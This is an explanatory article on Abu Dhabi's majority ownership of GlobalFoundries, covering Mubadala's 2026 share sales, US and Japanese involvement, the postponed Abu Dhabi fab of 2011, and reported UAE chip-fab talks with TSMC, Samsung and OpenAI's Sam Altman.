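# Abu Dhabi's semiconductor ambitions: GlobalFoundries and the plans for chip factories in the UAE

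## Mubadala's ownership of GlobalFoundries

Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), has been the majority owner of GlobalFoundries, one of the world's largest contract chipmakers, since 2009. GlobalFoundries runs factories in the United States, Germany and Singapore, but none in Abu Dhabi. The emirate planned a plant near its airport but put the project on hold in 2011. Later talks involving TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea have not led to a plant either.

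A chip factory is called a fab, short for fabrication plant. Its machines build up circuits layer by layer on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A foundry is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia and AMD, for instance, design processors but own no fabs, so they pay foundries to make their chips. TSMC is the largest foundry by a wide margin.

Foundries sell their manufacturing processes by generation, each named in nanometres (billionths of a metre). The number once matched the size of a real feature on the chip. It is now little more than a label, but a lower number still means smaller transistors, so more of them fit on a chip and each uses less energy. The newest processes make leading-edge chips, including the most powerful AI processors. Older processes stay in production for decades because the chips that control a car's brakes or a phone's radio benefit little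 from smaller transistors and are much cheaper to make without them.

Mubadala is an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi's government. Its business is worth $302 billion, according to *Mubadala Technology Investment Company in Sale of GlobalFoundries Shares for $1.8 Billion* (2026), a notice from Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that acted for Mubadala. Another state company, the Advanced Technology Investment Company (ATIC), co-founded GlobalFoundries and later became part of Mubadala. Abu Dhabi formed a third state company, MGX, in 2024 to invest in AI. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE president's brother, oversees it. Mubadala, not MGX, owns the GlobalFoundries shares.

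### From AMD's factories to a listed company

GlobalFoundries began as the manufacturing arm of AMD, the American processor company. By 2008 AMD was losing money and could not keep paying for new fabs. In October of that year it announced that it would give up manufacturing and move its factories, then in Dresden, into a new company formed with ATIC. ATIC paid $2.1 billion, of which $700 million went to AMD for part of its holding and $1.4 billion went into the new company as capital. ATIC also promised at least $3.6 billion more over five years, and the new company took on about $1.2 billion of AMD's debt.

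The first version of the deal gave ATIC 55.6% of the shares. Revised terms in December 2008 raised that to about 65.8% and left AMD with 34.2%. GlobalFoundries opened for business in March 2009 and started building a fab in Malta, New York, that summer.

GlobalFoundries needed more customers, because at first AMD was nearly its only one. In September 2009 ATIC agreed to buy Chartered Semiconductor of Singapore, which had working fabs and many outside customers, for about $1.8 billion. ATIC merged Chartered into GlobalFoundries the following January. AMD gave up its last shares in March 2012, which left Abu Dhabi as the sole owner.

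GlobalFoundries acquired IBM's chip business in a deal announced in 2014 and completed in July 2015. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business, which was losing money. GlobalFoundries gained engineers, patents and two American plants, in East Fishkill, New York, and near Burlington, Vermont. It has since sold the East Fishkill plant but still makes chips at the one in Vermont.

Mubadala put far more into GlobalFoundries than the initial $2.1 billion. A footnote in GlobalFoundries' *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) records that Mubadala lent to the company under facilities agreed between 2012 and 2016. On 3 October 2021, they converted the remaining balance of about $10.1 billion into capital. Mubadala received no new shares because it was already the sole owner. GlobalFoundries listed on Nasdaq on 28 October at $47 a share, in an offering that raised about $2.6 billion. The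 company has made profits in recent years, including $888 million in 2025, but it still had accumulated losses of $12.4 billion at the end of that year.

### The end of the 7-nanometre process

Until 2018 Abu Dhabi's GlobalFoundries was competing to make the most advanced chips. At its fab in Malta, New York, it made 14-nanometre chips with a process licensed from Samsung and was preparing to move to 7 nanometres. It stopped the 7-nanometre work on 27 August 2018, saying that it could not afford to equip the fab for the new process and would concentrate on specialised versions of older ones. AMD, the customer for whom the 7-nanometre work mattered most, moved its newest processors to TSMC.

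Management left open a return to 7 nanometres if someone supplied the money. Nobody did, including Mubadala, which had already lent the company more than $10 billion. Leading-edge manufacturing requires a new round of spending every two or three years, and a foundry recovers that money only if large customers commit to big orders. GlobalFoundries had too few such orders, despite its rich owner. This history is relevant to later proposals for fabs in the UAE, which tend to present Abu Dhabi's wealth as what makes them possible.

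Mubadala controls a large foundry that cannot make the processors Abu Dhabi's AI companies want. GlobalFoundries' most advanced process is still 12 nanometres. Nvidia's A100, the processor behind many of the large AI models of the early 2020s, came out in 2020 on TSMC's 7-nanometre process, and its successors use even newer processes. Developing a process that could make such chips would take GlobalFoundries years of work and many billions of dollars.

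GlobalFoundries does supply AI data centres with another product, silicon photonics, which is its strength. These chips send data as light through the optical cables that link a data centre's machines. *GlobalFoundries Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Johansen, 2026) reports that sales to communications and data-centre customers grew 81% in a year and made up about 17% of the company's $1.9 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The company expects about $500 million from silicon photonics in 2026.

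In October 2026 GlobalFoundries also signed a five-year, $2 billion agreement with TSMC to make silicon interposers in Malta. An interposer is a slab of silicon under an AI processor and its memory chips that carries the wiring between them. It has no leading-edge transistors, so a fab with older equipment can make it. According to Johansen, TSMC will share the capital cost and volume production should start in the first half of 2028. The agreement gives GlobalFoundries a place in the supply chain for leading-edge AI chips, though TSMC still makes the processors.

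### The share sales of 2026

Mubadala reduced its stake in GlobalFoundries over the course of 2026. It started with exactly 450.4 million of 556.4 million shares, or 80.94%, according to the company's March prospectus, though many accounts give the figure as 82%.

In March Mubadala sold 27.3 million shares. The public bought 20 million of them at $42 each, and GlobalFoundries bought back the other 7.3 million for about $300 million and cancelled them. Mubadala sold almost 5% of the company, but its stake fell by less than four points, to 77.05%, because the cancellation reduced the total to 549.1 million shares. Mubadala took in about $1.1 billion from these sales. The underwriters also had a 30-day option to buy another 3 million shares, which would bring the total sold to roughly 30 million and Mubadala's stake to 76.5%.

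Mubadala made the second sale in late May. Cleary Gottlieb put the proceeds at approximately $1.8 billion and described the sale as a block trade under Rule 144, a US securities rule that lets a large shareholder sell without a prospectus. The terms are therefore less well documented than those of the March sale. Reports put the block at about 22 million shares but disagree on the price. If the reported proceeds and share count are right, Mubadala received about $82 a share, nearly twice the March price. A sale of that size would have reduced its holding from 423 million shares after March to about 401 million, or 73% of the company.

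| Point in 2026 | Mubadala's shares | All shares | Mubadala's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the March sale | 450.4 million | 556.4 million | 80.9% |
| After the March sale and buyback | 423.0 million | 549.1 million | 77.05% |
| After the May sale | about 401 million | about 549 million | about 73% |
| After the US government's first shares | about 401 million | about 559 million | about 72% |
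| If the US government reaches 7% | about 401 million | about 590 million | about 68% |

The last three rows are calculated from the figures above and below. They assume that the underwriters did not use their March option and that GlobalFoundries does not buy back or issue any other shares. If the underwriters did use the option, each figure would be about half a percentage point lower.

### How Washington has treated a foreign state owner

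The last two rows of the table are there because the US government has become a shareholder. That came long after an unpromising start. In 2006, another UAE state company, DP World of Dubai, bought the operator of several American port terminals. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for national security risks, had approved the deal, but Congress objected so strongly that DP World sold the terminals.

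The same committee, CFIUS, reviewed ATIC's purchase less than three years later and approved it without a comparable fight. It helped that AMD's working fabs were in Germany and that its American fab, with the jobs it would bring, was still only planned. The 2015 IBM deal was more sensitive because IBM's plants were the US military's main "trusted" source of advanced chips. A trusted supplier is one that the Defense Department has vetted to make sensitive parts without leaks or tampering. CFIUS cleared that sale too, and GlobalFoundries kept the trusted status and the defence work, so a company owned by a Gulf government has been making chips for American weapons for more than a decade. In 2023 the Defense Department gave it a new ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion.

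The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside federal money for chipmaking in the United States, and in November 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce awarded GlobalFoundries up to $1.5 billion of it. In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with GlobalFoundries*, the department justified the award by saying that GlobalFoundries was one of only four companies outside China that could make current and mature chips on this scale, and the only one of them with its headquarters in the United States. The announcement did not mention Abu Dhabi. In making the award, Washington cared more about the location of the company's fabs and headquarters than about its ownership.

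The award supports projects in Malta and Burlington, and the company receives the money as it reaches construction and production milestones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the programme. The sum has grown slightly, and the institute's project page, *GlobalFoundries (New York)*, lists up to $1.587 billion towards about $14 billion of investment. The terms include national-security restrictions and five years of conditions on share buybacks, but the company still bought $300 million of its own shares from Mubadala in March 2026.

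In the same month as the award, the Commerce Department fined GlobalFoundries $500,000 for breaking US export controls, which require a government licence to send certain chips, tools or know-how abroad. The company had shipped $17 million of products without a licence to a Chinese firm linked to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

### Japan's money and the American stake

In October 2026, GlobalFoundries announced the largest project yet, two new fabs at Malta for which Japan would provide up to $21 billion as part of the investment Tokyo had promised in its trade agreement with the Trump administration. According to the company's release, published by Design & Reuse as *GlobalFoundries selected to operate two new semiconductor fabs in New York*, about $10 billion would go to the first fab, which should open in 2029, and about the same to the second. Neither would be a leading-edge plant,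 and each would process about 900,000 wafers a year, mostly for cars, industrial equipment and communications.

Dina (2026), in *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%*, reports that the partners have committed only to the first fab and will decide on the second before the end of 2028, depending on demand. The US government and Japanese interests will jointly own the buildings and machines. GlobalFoundries will supply the technology and run the fabs for fees lasting at least 20 years.

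Ironically for Abu Dhabi, the Japanese government is paying for GlobalFoundries fabs on a scale well beyond ATIC's initial investment, but they are being built in New York. Tim Breen, the chief executive, explained why his company was chosen by saying that "fabs of this scale require more than capital". He was promoting GlobalFoundries, but the remark fits the company's history. Japan needed an operator with a manufacturing process, a trained workforce and a site with permits, and GlobalFoundries had all of these at Malta. Mubadala will benefit only indirectly, through its share of whatever the fees add to profits.

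Alongside the fab deal, the Commerce Department agreed to move $955 million of the existing CHIPS award to silicon photonics, related communications chips and advanced packaging (the assembly of several chips into one unit). Under a separate agreement, the department will receive about 4% of GlobalFoundries, which Breen said would raise the government's stake from 3% to 7%.

The source of the first 3% is less clear. It more likely came from two smaller awards earlier in 2026 than from the 2024 award, which was a grant. In May the government agreed to provide $375 million for a domestic foundry for quantum-computing chips, and in July GlobalFoundries (2026) announced a letter of intent for another $300 million for silicon photonics. This inference is based only on the dates and amounts.

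The share count shows that the government did not yet hold the full 3% when Breen spoke. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *GlobalFoundries Q3 2026* (2026), the company issued 9.9 million shares to the government in the third quarter and booked a $441 million charge for them. Those shares are about 1.8% of the company. The rest of the 3% and the new 4% were still to come, and management called the timing and amount of further share issues uncertain.

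These are new shares, so they dilute every existing owner and would reduce Mubadala's stake from 73% to about 68%. The common estimate of about 70% counts only the October agreement, but the 73% figure dates from May, before the government had received any shares, so the government's full 7% dilutes it. Johansen reports that management expects about 600 million shares from 2027, including shares promised to employees, which implies a similar or slightly smaller stake for Mubadala.

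### Control of the board

Mubadala still controls GlobalFoundries with a 68% stake. Each share carries one vote, so it can decide any ordinary resolution by itself. *Mubadala* (2026), an unsigned set of investor's notes on GlobalFoundries' annual report, lists further rights under an agreement signed when the company listed. Mubadala may nominate a majority of the directors while it owns more than half of the shares. This entitlement falls in steps as the stake shrinks, to half of the board below 50% and to 20% of the board below 20%. Mubadala can also veto a change of control or a major change to the company's capital as long as it holds at least 30%. The notes list five directors as Mubadala's choices.

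Breen was a senior figure at Mubadala before becoming chief executive of GlobalFoundries, and the finance chief, Sam Franklin, also came from Mubadala.

Changing GlobalFoundries' articles requires a special resolution, which takes two-thirds of the votes cast under the rules in the company's prospectus. Mubadala could easily pass one alone when it held 80.94% of the shares, and its current 67% or 68% is just enough. Another sale the size of May's would cut its stake to about 64%. The other shareholders could then block a change, but only if about nine in ten of their shares voted against it. With a 7% stake, the US government would hold about a fifth of those shares, so the others could not block a change without its votes.

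## The chip factory Abu Dhabi planned to open in 2015

Abu Dhabi's leaders wanted GlobalFoundries to bring chipmaking to the emirate as well as to earn money abroad. In November 2009 ATIC's chairman, Waleed Al Muhairi, told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi to expect the emirate's first chip factory within four years. He also predicted that the chip industry would employ up to 40,000 people there, according to The Next Web (2009). ATIC had not yet chosen a site.

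### Site, price and start date

ATIC chose a site in June 2010, three square kilometres of land next to Abu Dhabi International Airport. It announced the choice alongside expansions of the fabs in Dresden and in Malta, New York. GlobalFoundries (2010) gave floor areas, monthly output and dates for the two expansions, but for Abu Dhabi it offered to share its expertise in the near term and promised a manufacturing presence only in the "long term". ATIC's chief executive, Ibrahim Ajami, called the plan "very preliminary" in The National's *ATIC in $3.6bn expansion*.

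Four months later, The National's *Pioneering chip plant in Abu Dhabi to cost at least $6bn* reported that ATIC expected to spend $6 billion to $7 billion and start production in 2015. The figure was a general estimate rather than a costing of a particular design. ATIC's spokesman described it as what a state-of-the-art fab would cost "anywhere in the world".

In May 2011, MEED, a Middle East business magazine, reported that M+W Group, the German firm building the Malta plant, had won the contract to design and build the fab. On 20 May, ATIC confirmed that construction would start in 2012 and production in 2015. GlobalFoundries had not yet decided what the fab would make. It said this would depend on market demand, according to CIO Australia's *GlobalFoundries to construct Abu Dhabi plant next year* (2011).

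Six months later, in November 2011, Ajami announced that ATIC had postponed the project and would not break ground in 2012. The board had decided "that we should not have another facility right now" and would reconsider before the end of that year. In the same interview, published in The National as *Chip maker delays plan for factory in capital*, Ajami said that both companies were still committed to Abu Dhabi but would concentrate on Malta, which had already cost ATIC more than $4 billion.

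Many people expected a short delay. One contractor told MEED to expect tenders in 2012, and in the spring of that year GlobalFoundries' chief executive, Ajit Manocha, called the Abu Dhabi fab "a question of when not if". But when the promised review was due, Ajami gave no date. TradeArabia's *ATIC eyes profit in 2015; UAE plant on hold* (2012) quotes him as "still assessing the timing, the demand equation". A second-hand report in APH Networks' *Globalfoundries Delays Abu Dhabi Fab to Concentrate on Profitability* (2012) put the new date at 2018 to 2020, but neither company is known to have confirmed it.

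### What the fab was for

Ajami gave the basic reason at a trade show in Taipei in June 2010: "oil is finite and will one day run out" (domain-b, *ATIC plans to make Abu Dhabi a hub for semiconductor production*, 2010). The government also needed skilled work for its citizens, most of whom had traditionally worked in the public sector. That sector had little room left to hire, with some ministries spending as much as 92% of their budgets on salaries, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's journal.

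Chipmaking suited a rich country with few workers. Ranjit Rajan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, pointed out that the UAE could not compete with cheap labour in most electronics manufacturing, but that a fab needs a lot of capital and relatively few people.

The same feature made a fab a poor way to create jobs directly. ATIC expected the plant to employ 1,000 to 1,500 people, or $4 million to $7 million of investment per job. The larger forecasts depended on suppliers, design firms and other companies setting up nearby. Industry officials quoted in The National's *Abu Dhabi controlled chip maker doubles spend to $5.4bn* hoped for as many as 6,000 jobs over ten years and a contribution of up to $4 billion to the local economy.

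ATIC therefore planned what it called a technology cluster, with the fab at its centre. The cluster was supposed to provide most of the jobs, but it was the part of the plan that ATIC could least control. GlobalFoundries had a precedent in Malta, where it counted 1,800 direct and 7,200 indirect jobs by late 2012. But Malta is close to Albany, where IBM and a specialised nanotechnology college were already doing chip research. HEXUS reported from the Taipei show that Ajami acknowledged Abu Dhabi had neither infrastructure nor trained people to begin with.

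### Training a workforce for a fab that did not exist

ATIC began training people well before the factory was due to open. Its Al Nokhba ("the elite") programme sent 20 Emirati science and engineering students to the Dresden fab for a summer internship in 2009. The programme expanded to 60 students in 2010, half of them women, and added scholarships. Another 55 finished internships in Dresden and Singapore in July 2011, according to Al Bawaba's *55 Elite UAE students graduate Al Nokhba Internship Program* (2011). ATIC also ran science courses for schoolchildren and set up a diploma in semiconductor technology at Abu Dhabi Polytechnic.

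ATIC's technician course with Singapore Polytechnic was the training most closely tied to the fab. ATIC announced that the course would prepare trainees for work at the "upcoming" Abu Dhabi plant (Zawya, *ATIC partners with Singapore Polytechnic to train next generation*, 2011). They would spend six months studying in Abu Dhabi, a year at the polytechnic and a year in GlobalFoundries' Singapore fab. ATIC had picked a first class of 40 by January 2011, and the number rose to about 50 by May.

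The course was due to start in the second quarter of 2011, so the trainees would have been finishing their first six months at about the time ATIC postponed the fab. If they kept to the schedule, they qualified in late 2013 with no plant in Abu Dhabi to employ them. It is unclear how many of the trainees finished or where they went to work. At least one of the Al Nokhba students took a full-time job at GlobalFoundries.

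The university work lasted longer. Most of it was at Masdar Institute, a graduate research university near the airport. In April 2012, five months after the postponement, ATIC and the German state of Saxony pledged $2.4 million each for paired laboratories at Masdar and the Technical University of Dresden. Khalifa University's *Abu Dhabi and Saxony to Host Twin Semiconductor Research Labs* (2012) describes their subject as stacking chips to make them faster and save energy. Each lab would start with 10 to 12 graduate students. That September GlobalFoundries gave seven Masdar students and staff access to its design tools and took three students as interns in Dresden.

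Masdar opened its own cleanroom, a filtered space where researchers can make small numbers of chips, in November 2013. ATIC had paid for it as part of the research partnership. The researchers still relied on GlobalFoundries' Dresden fab for larger batches, according to Khalifa University's *ATIC Cleanroom at Masdar Institute Fully Operational* (2013). Masdar could therefore do useful chip research without a commercial fab nearby, and it did so until it merged into Khalifa University in 2017.

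ATIC put about 100 million dirhams ($27 million) into research programmes in the three years to late 2012, according to The National's *GlobalFoundries 'in profit' by 2015*. That was a small sum by the standards of the industry. GlobalFoundries spent more than $5 billion on plant and equipment in 2011 alone.

### Why ATIC postponed it

ATIC blamed the world economy, with some justification. The research firm Gartner had just cut its forecast for PC market growth from 9.3% to 3.8%, while Samsung and others were adding foundry capacity. Some in the industry were sceptical. SemiWiki, an industry blog, pointed to a forecast that the chip market would grow by 9% in 2012. Worldwide chip sales instead fell by almost 3% that year.

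GlobalFoundries did much better than the market. Its revenue rose 34% in the first nine months of 2012, and that August it was due to start extending the Malta fab by 90,000 square feet, citing "increasingly strong demand" in an announcement reposted by TechPowerUp. The market slowdown may explain why GlobalFoundries cut its capital spending from about $5 billion in 2011 to $3.5 billion in 2012, but it does not explain why the Abu Dhabi plant was delayed rather than the Malta extension.

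Lack of money does not explain it either. Mubadala lost 4.5 billion dirhams ($1.2 billion) in 2011, the year it absorbed ATIC. But according to its *Consolidated financial statements*, the Abu Dhabi government put another 28.2 billion dirhams ($7.7 billion) into the group in 2012, mainly in cash. This was more than the estimated cost of the fab, though Mubadala had many other projects to pay for.

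A more plausible reason is that Malta was nearly finished and Abu Dhabi was an empty site. Stopping work in New York would have left billions of dollars tied up in a plant that was producing nothing. Other governments were also helping to pay for GlobalFoundries' existing sites. The company received $421 million in grants and allowances in 2010, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*, which list Germany, Saxony, Singapore and New York among the sources. Any grant for a fab in Abu Dhabi would have come from the government that already owned most of the company. Building there would therefore have cost Abu Dhabi more than building at the existing sites, though neither ATIC nor GlobalFoundries gave this as a reason.

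The trade press suspected trouble inside GlobalFoundries, and good evidence supports that suspicion. The company was struggling with yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. AMD's *Form 10-K* for 2011 shows that the two companies changed their contract that April to tie AMD's price for 32-nanometre wafers to the number of working chips. In September AMD cut its revenue forecast and blamed poor 32-nanometre yields in Dresden.

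CRN's *GlobalFoundries Delays Construction of New Facility, Citing 'Economic Uncertainty'* also mentions rumours that AMD would cancel 28-nanometre chips it had planned to make at GlobalFoundries. AMD declined to comment, but the rumours turned out to be at least partly right. In March 2012, AMD gave up its last GlobalFoundries shares and agreed to pay $425 million in return for the right to have some 28-nanometre processors made elsewhere.

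That mattered because GlobalFoundries still relied heavily on AMD. Even after the Chartered purchase, AMD accounted for 37% of the money customers owed GlobalFoundries at the end of 2010. AMD was also the main buyer of GlobalFoundries' most advanced processes, the kind the company would have to sell from a new leading-edge fab.

No published document links these problems to the board's decision. GlobalFoundries came closest to acknowledging a link when its spokesman, Jason Gorss, told CRN that the company was reviewing its expansion plans to make sure they matched "customers' needs". Still, a fourth manufacturing site would have been hard to justify while the main customer for the newest processes was looking for another supplier.

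The theory about wafer size has much less support. Most advanced fabs used wafers 300 millimetres across, and the industry expected to move to 450 millimetres. The larger wafer has 2.25 times the area, so it yields more chips, but it needs new machines. A 300-millimetre fab opening in 2015 might have been out of date within a few years. Softpedia's *Globalfoundries Delays Its Plans to Build a Fab in Abu Dhabi* presented this only as a hypothesis. GlobalFoundries joined a 450-millimetre research consortium in September 2011, but it also kept expanding its 300-millimetre fab in Malta. The industry later dropped the larger size.

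MEED's sources gave another explanation, which is probably wrong. They said Intel had put on hold a plant in Dalian, China, that was to use components from Abu Dhabi. But Intel had opened the plant in October 2010 and made its own chips there.

Staffing may have played some part. Ahmed Al Bloushi, a senior member of ATIC's research unit, told Knowledge at Wharton that there was no rush and that ATIC would wait until "the local population is ready to work in these jobs". But ATIC already knew about the skills shortage when it set the 2015 date, so the shortage better explains why it was willing to wait than why it changed its mind in 2011.

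### Where the money went

Mubadala spent 16 billion dirhams ($4.3 billion) on ATIC's business in 2011, mostly on the fabs in Germany, Singapore and New York, according to The National's *GlobalFoundries chips away at top spot*. GlobalFoundries planned to invest about $3 billion in 2012, and The National's *Globalfoundries' $3 billion plan to feed appetite for chips* reported that only a small portion would go towards planning the Abu Dhabi fab.

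The largest commitment came in January 2014, when Ajami told Reuters that Mubadala had promised another $9 billion to $10 billion to expand the Malta fab over the next two years so that it could make 20- and 14-nanometre chips (Al Arabiya, *Abu Dhabi’s ATIC to invest up to $10bn in U.S. chip plant*). Mubadala planned to spend considerably more on expanding this one American fab than ATIC had expected to pay for a complete one in Abu Dhabi. Ajami said the company was still investing in research, development and training in Abu Dhabi.

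Later expansions also went abroad. In 2021 GlobalFoundries started building a fab in Singapore for more than $4 billion, and Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, took part in the groundbreaking. In June 2025 GlobalFoundries announced a $16 billion plan for its sites in New York and Vermont, as reported in The National's *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries plans $16bn investment to expand US semiconductor manufacturing* (2025).

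### A project nobody cancelled

Mubadala and GlobalFoundries appear never to have formally cancelled the Abu Dhabi fab. The Reuters report of January 2014, more than two years after the postponement, still described it as a plan "put on hold". After that, the company's announcements no longer mentioned it.

GlobalFoundries also abandoned a fab in Chengdu, China, which it had built but never brought into production. In May 2020 the company filed official closure notices and offered severance pay to the last 74 employees (Geng, 2020, *GlobalFoundries Abandons Chengdu Wafer Fab*). GlobalFoundries had to close the Chengdu plant because it had a building and a workforce, whereas the Abu Dhabi plan had only a site and a reported design contract, so the companies could let it lapse without an announcement.

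## Altman's chip plan and the talks with TSMC and Samsung

Talk of chipmaking in the UAE began again almost a decade after Abu Dhabi's fab plan dropped out of the news. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expected a shortage of AI processors by the end of the 2020s, and in late 2023 he began asking investors in the UAE to help pay for factories that could make more of them.

Most of what is known about this proposal and the UAE's later talks with TSMC and Samsung comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The companies have confirmed very little, and TSMC denies that it plans to build in the region.

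### Altman's proposal

The fullest account comes from the New York Times, which interviewed nine people close to the discussions. Its article also appeared in the Oman Observer as *Behind OpenAI’s audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024). Under the plan, the UAE would pay for several fabs, which can cost up to $43 billion each, lowering manufacturing costs for chipmakers such as TSMC. TSMC could then make more processors for Nvidia, and OpenAI and other companies would put them into new data centres. Altman's team discussed building the data centres in the UAE, which has surplus electricity.

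A large part of the price of a leading-edge wafer goes towards the cost of the fab and its machines. If a government pays that cost and does not insist on a commercial return, the foundry can charge less and make the same profit, but the government bears the loss if demand falls short. It is unclear what return Altman offered the UAE.

The first sums reported in the press were fairly small. Altman's talks with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees, had focused on raising $8 billion to $10 billion, according to Ludlow, Bass and colleagues (2024) in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips*. G42's money alone would not have paid for one leading-edge fab. Their sources said Altman wanted a global network of fabs and was also talking to SoftBank, the Japanese investment company. GZERO Media's *Sam Altman’s chip ambitions* gives the project's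 code name as Tigris.

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported a far larger figure, $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Only one of the newspaper's sources gave that range, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars To Reshape Business of Chips*. The upper figure is about 13 times the world's 2023 chip sales of $527 billion. Alexis Serfaty, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, called the sum "preposterously high and also seemingly arbitrary" and estimated that $7 trillion would buy 300 fabs (Nover, in *Sam Altman’s wish on a $7 trillion star*).

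Altman apparently had far fewer fabs in mind. Two people told the New York Times that Altman, visiting TSMC's headquarters in Taiwan early in the fundraising, said his vision would take $7 trillion, many years, 36 fabs and more data centres. Even at $43 billion each, 36 fabs would cost about $1.5 trillion, so most of the money must have been for data centres and whatever else the plan included.

TSMC's executives found the plan ridiculous and began calling Altman a "podcasting bro", according to one of the two people. They had good reason to be wary because, as the newspaper pointed out, even a few extra plants would have been a very risky investment.

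OpenAI disputes the figure. "We are not, nor have we ever been considering multitrillion-dollar projects," its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the newspaper. She said that OpenAI was exploring projects on the scale of hundreds of billions of dollars, while AI infrastructure worldwide could cost trillions over several decades. The denial is hard to accept in full, because the two people briefed on the Taiwan visit understood the $7 trillion as the cost of Altman's own plan, and the Journal's source had described a similar sum as what the project might need to raise. Altman may, however, have meant it as the cost for the whole industry.

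According to all nine of the newspaper's sources, Altman had reduced the plan to hundreds of billions of dollars by September 2024. He now planned to help build data centres in the United States first, partly to win over officials who objected to a large role for the UAE.

### MGX and the question of location

In March 2024, the week MGX launched, the Financial Times reported that it was in early talks to fund OpenAI's chip venture. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi-backed firm in talks to invest in OpenAI chip venture* (2024) says the newspaper had two sources and names Mubadala and G42 as MGX's founding partners. MGX did not respond when the New York Times asked about the plan that September, but the UAE's minister for AI, Omar Sultan Al Olama, told the newspaper that there "is a business case" for such a deal.

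The accounts differ on what MGX would have been paying for. An extract from the Financial Times article, published on the technology news site OODA Loop, describes a semiconductor business that would make OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia. According to the New York Times, the new fabs would help Nvidia make more chips. Altman may have pitched different versions to different people, or changed the plan between March and September.

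It is also unclear whether Altman wanted any of the fabs to be in Abu Dhabi. According to the Wall Street Journal's February report, TSMC would build and run them with Middle Eastern money, but "preferably in the US", as The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman aims to build trillion-dollar AI chip infrastructure* put it. The New York Times described factories and data centres around the world, including in the Middle East. In both accounts, the UAE would mainly provide money, as Abu Dhabi had already done for 15 years by paying for GlobalFoundries' fabs in other countries.

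### The talks with TSMC and Samsung in 2024

The Wall Street Journal next reported, on 22 September 2024, that senior TSMC executives had recently visited the UAE to discuss building a complex there comparable to the company's largest and most advanced sites in Taiwan. Senior figures from Samsung had also visited and were considering major chipmaking operations in the country in the coming years. Dey and Mishra write in *TSMC, Samsung consider building chip factories in UAE, WSJ reports* that, under the terms being discussed, the UAE would fund the projects, with a central role for Mubadala, and that the broader aim was to raise world chip production and lower prices without hurting chipmakers' profits.

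The projects could cost more than $100 billion. According to Taiwan News, the Journal put the cost of a state-of-the-art plant at up to $20 billion, so $100 billion would pay for at least five. At the New York Times's upper figure of $43 billion, it would pay for only two. The Journal and the Times published their estimates within days of each other, and the gap suggests that nobody had costed a particular design.

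The Journal's sources stressed that the talks were at an early stage and might come to nothing. CNBC's *TSMC and Samsung in talks with UAE to build chip megafactories* adds that both companies had spoken to US officials, who worried that chips from the plants might reach China.

None of the parties confirmed a project. TSMC told Reuters that it was "always open to constructive discussion" about developing the industry but had no new investment plans to disclose, and gave the New York Times almost the same answer a few days later. Samsung declined to comment. A Mubadala spokesperson said that the UAE had made chip production a strategic focus and that MGX was in "regular dialogue with partners around the world", but that there were no detailed plans for a plant. A spokesperson for the US National Security Council said only that the technology partnership with the UAE was "moving in the right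 direction" (The Decoder's *TSMC and Samsung consider building $100B chip factories in UAE*). None of these statements confirms or denies the executives' visits, but Mubadala's comes close to acknowledging that some talks were taking place.

### The link between Altman's plan and the talks

Many readers took the September talks to be Altman's plan being carried out, and the two have a lot in common. OpenAI had discussed funding with MGX and had met both TSMC and Samsung. In both cases the UAE would pay for fabs so that established chipmakers could produce more chips at a lower cost. Days after the Journal's report, the New York Times wrote that talks with the UAE, the chipmakers and the US Commerce Department were continuing.

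Kumar's *Global chip giants explore opening UAE factories* (2024) and TrendForce's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly in Talks to Build UAE Plants* (2024) each mention both the TSMC and Samsung executives' visits to the UAE and OpenAI's fundraising, but neither reports that one led to the other. None of this shows that the executives went because of Altman, or that OpenAI had any part in their meetings.

Abu Dhabi also had its own reasons to invite the chipmakers. MEED's *TSMC and Samsung in early UAE talks* notes that Mubadala had once planned a chip factory in the region, and the emirate had wanted one more than a decade before Altman's plan. Altman probably helped revive the idea, since the same companies had heard his proposal only months before the talks of September 2024, but it would be wrong to call those talks OpenAI's project.

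### The gigafab report of May 2025

The talks lost momentum towards the end of Joe Biden's presidency and resumed under Donald Trump, according to a Bloomberg report of 30 May 2025, republished by the Taipei Times as *TSMC evaluates advanced fab in UAE* (2025). TSMC was considering building an advanced plant in the UAE and had met several times over the previous few months with officials from MGX and with Steve Witkoff, the US special envoy to the Middle East.

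The project under discussion was a "gigafab", a complex of six factories like the one TSMC is building in Phoenix, Arizona. Bloomberg's sources didn't give its cost. TSMC's budget for Phoenix was $165 billion, but that also covered research and packaging facilities, so it is only a rough guide to what the project would cost.

Bloomberg described these conversations as a continuation of the Biden-era talks, so the evidence linking the 2025 talks to those of 2024 is much stronger than the evidence linking either to Altman. But Bloomberg reported talks only with TSMC, not Samsung, and the UAE's representatives came from MGX, whereas the Journal had described Mubadala's role as central.

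The sources expected a groundbreaking to be at least several years away and did not claim that TSMC had made any decision. They said the project depended on approval from Washington, where some senior officials opposed it. A TSMC spokeswoman declined to comment on "market rumors" and said the company was focusing on its current expansion. Witkoff's office, the White House, MGX and the UAE's foreign ministry did not respond.

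### Wei's denial

TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, answered the report on 3 June 2025 at its annual shareholders' meeting in Hsinchu, Taiwan. Wei said rumours were everywhere and joked that after the Middle East, "maybe Africa will be next", before answering "again, no" (FTV News' *TSMC CEO very confident about long-term prospects* (2025)). TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Reaffirms 2025 Sales Growth of 24–26%* (2025) translates his answer to a shareholder more strongly, as "Absolutely not". Wei said TSMC had no plans for a fab in the region because it had no customer there (Wu's *TSMC flags delays in Japan after ‘warm’ talks with Trump* (2025)).

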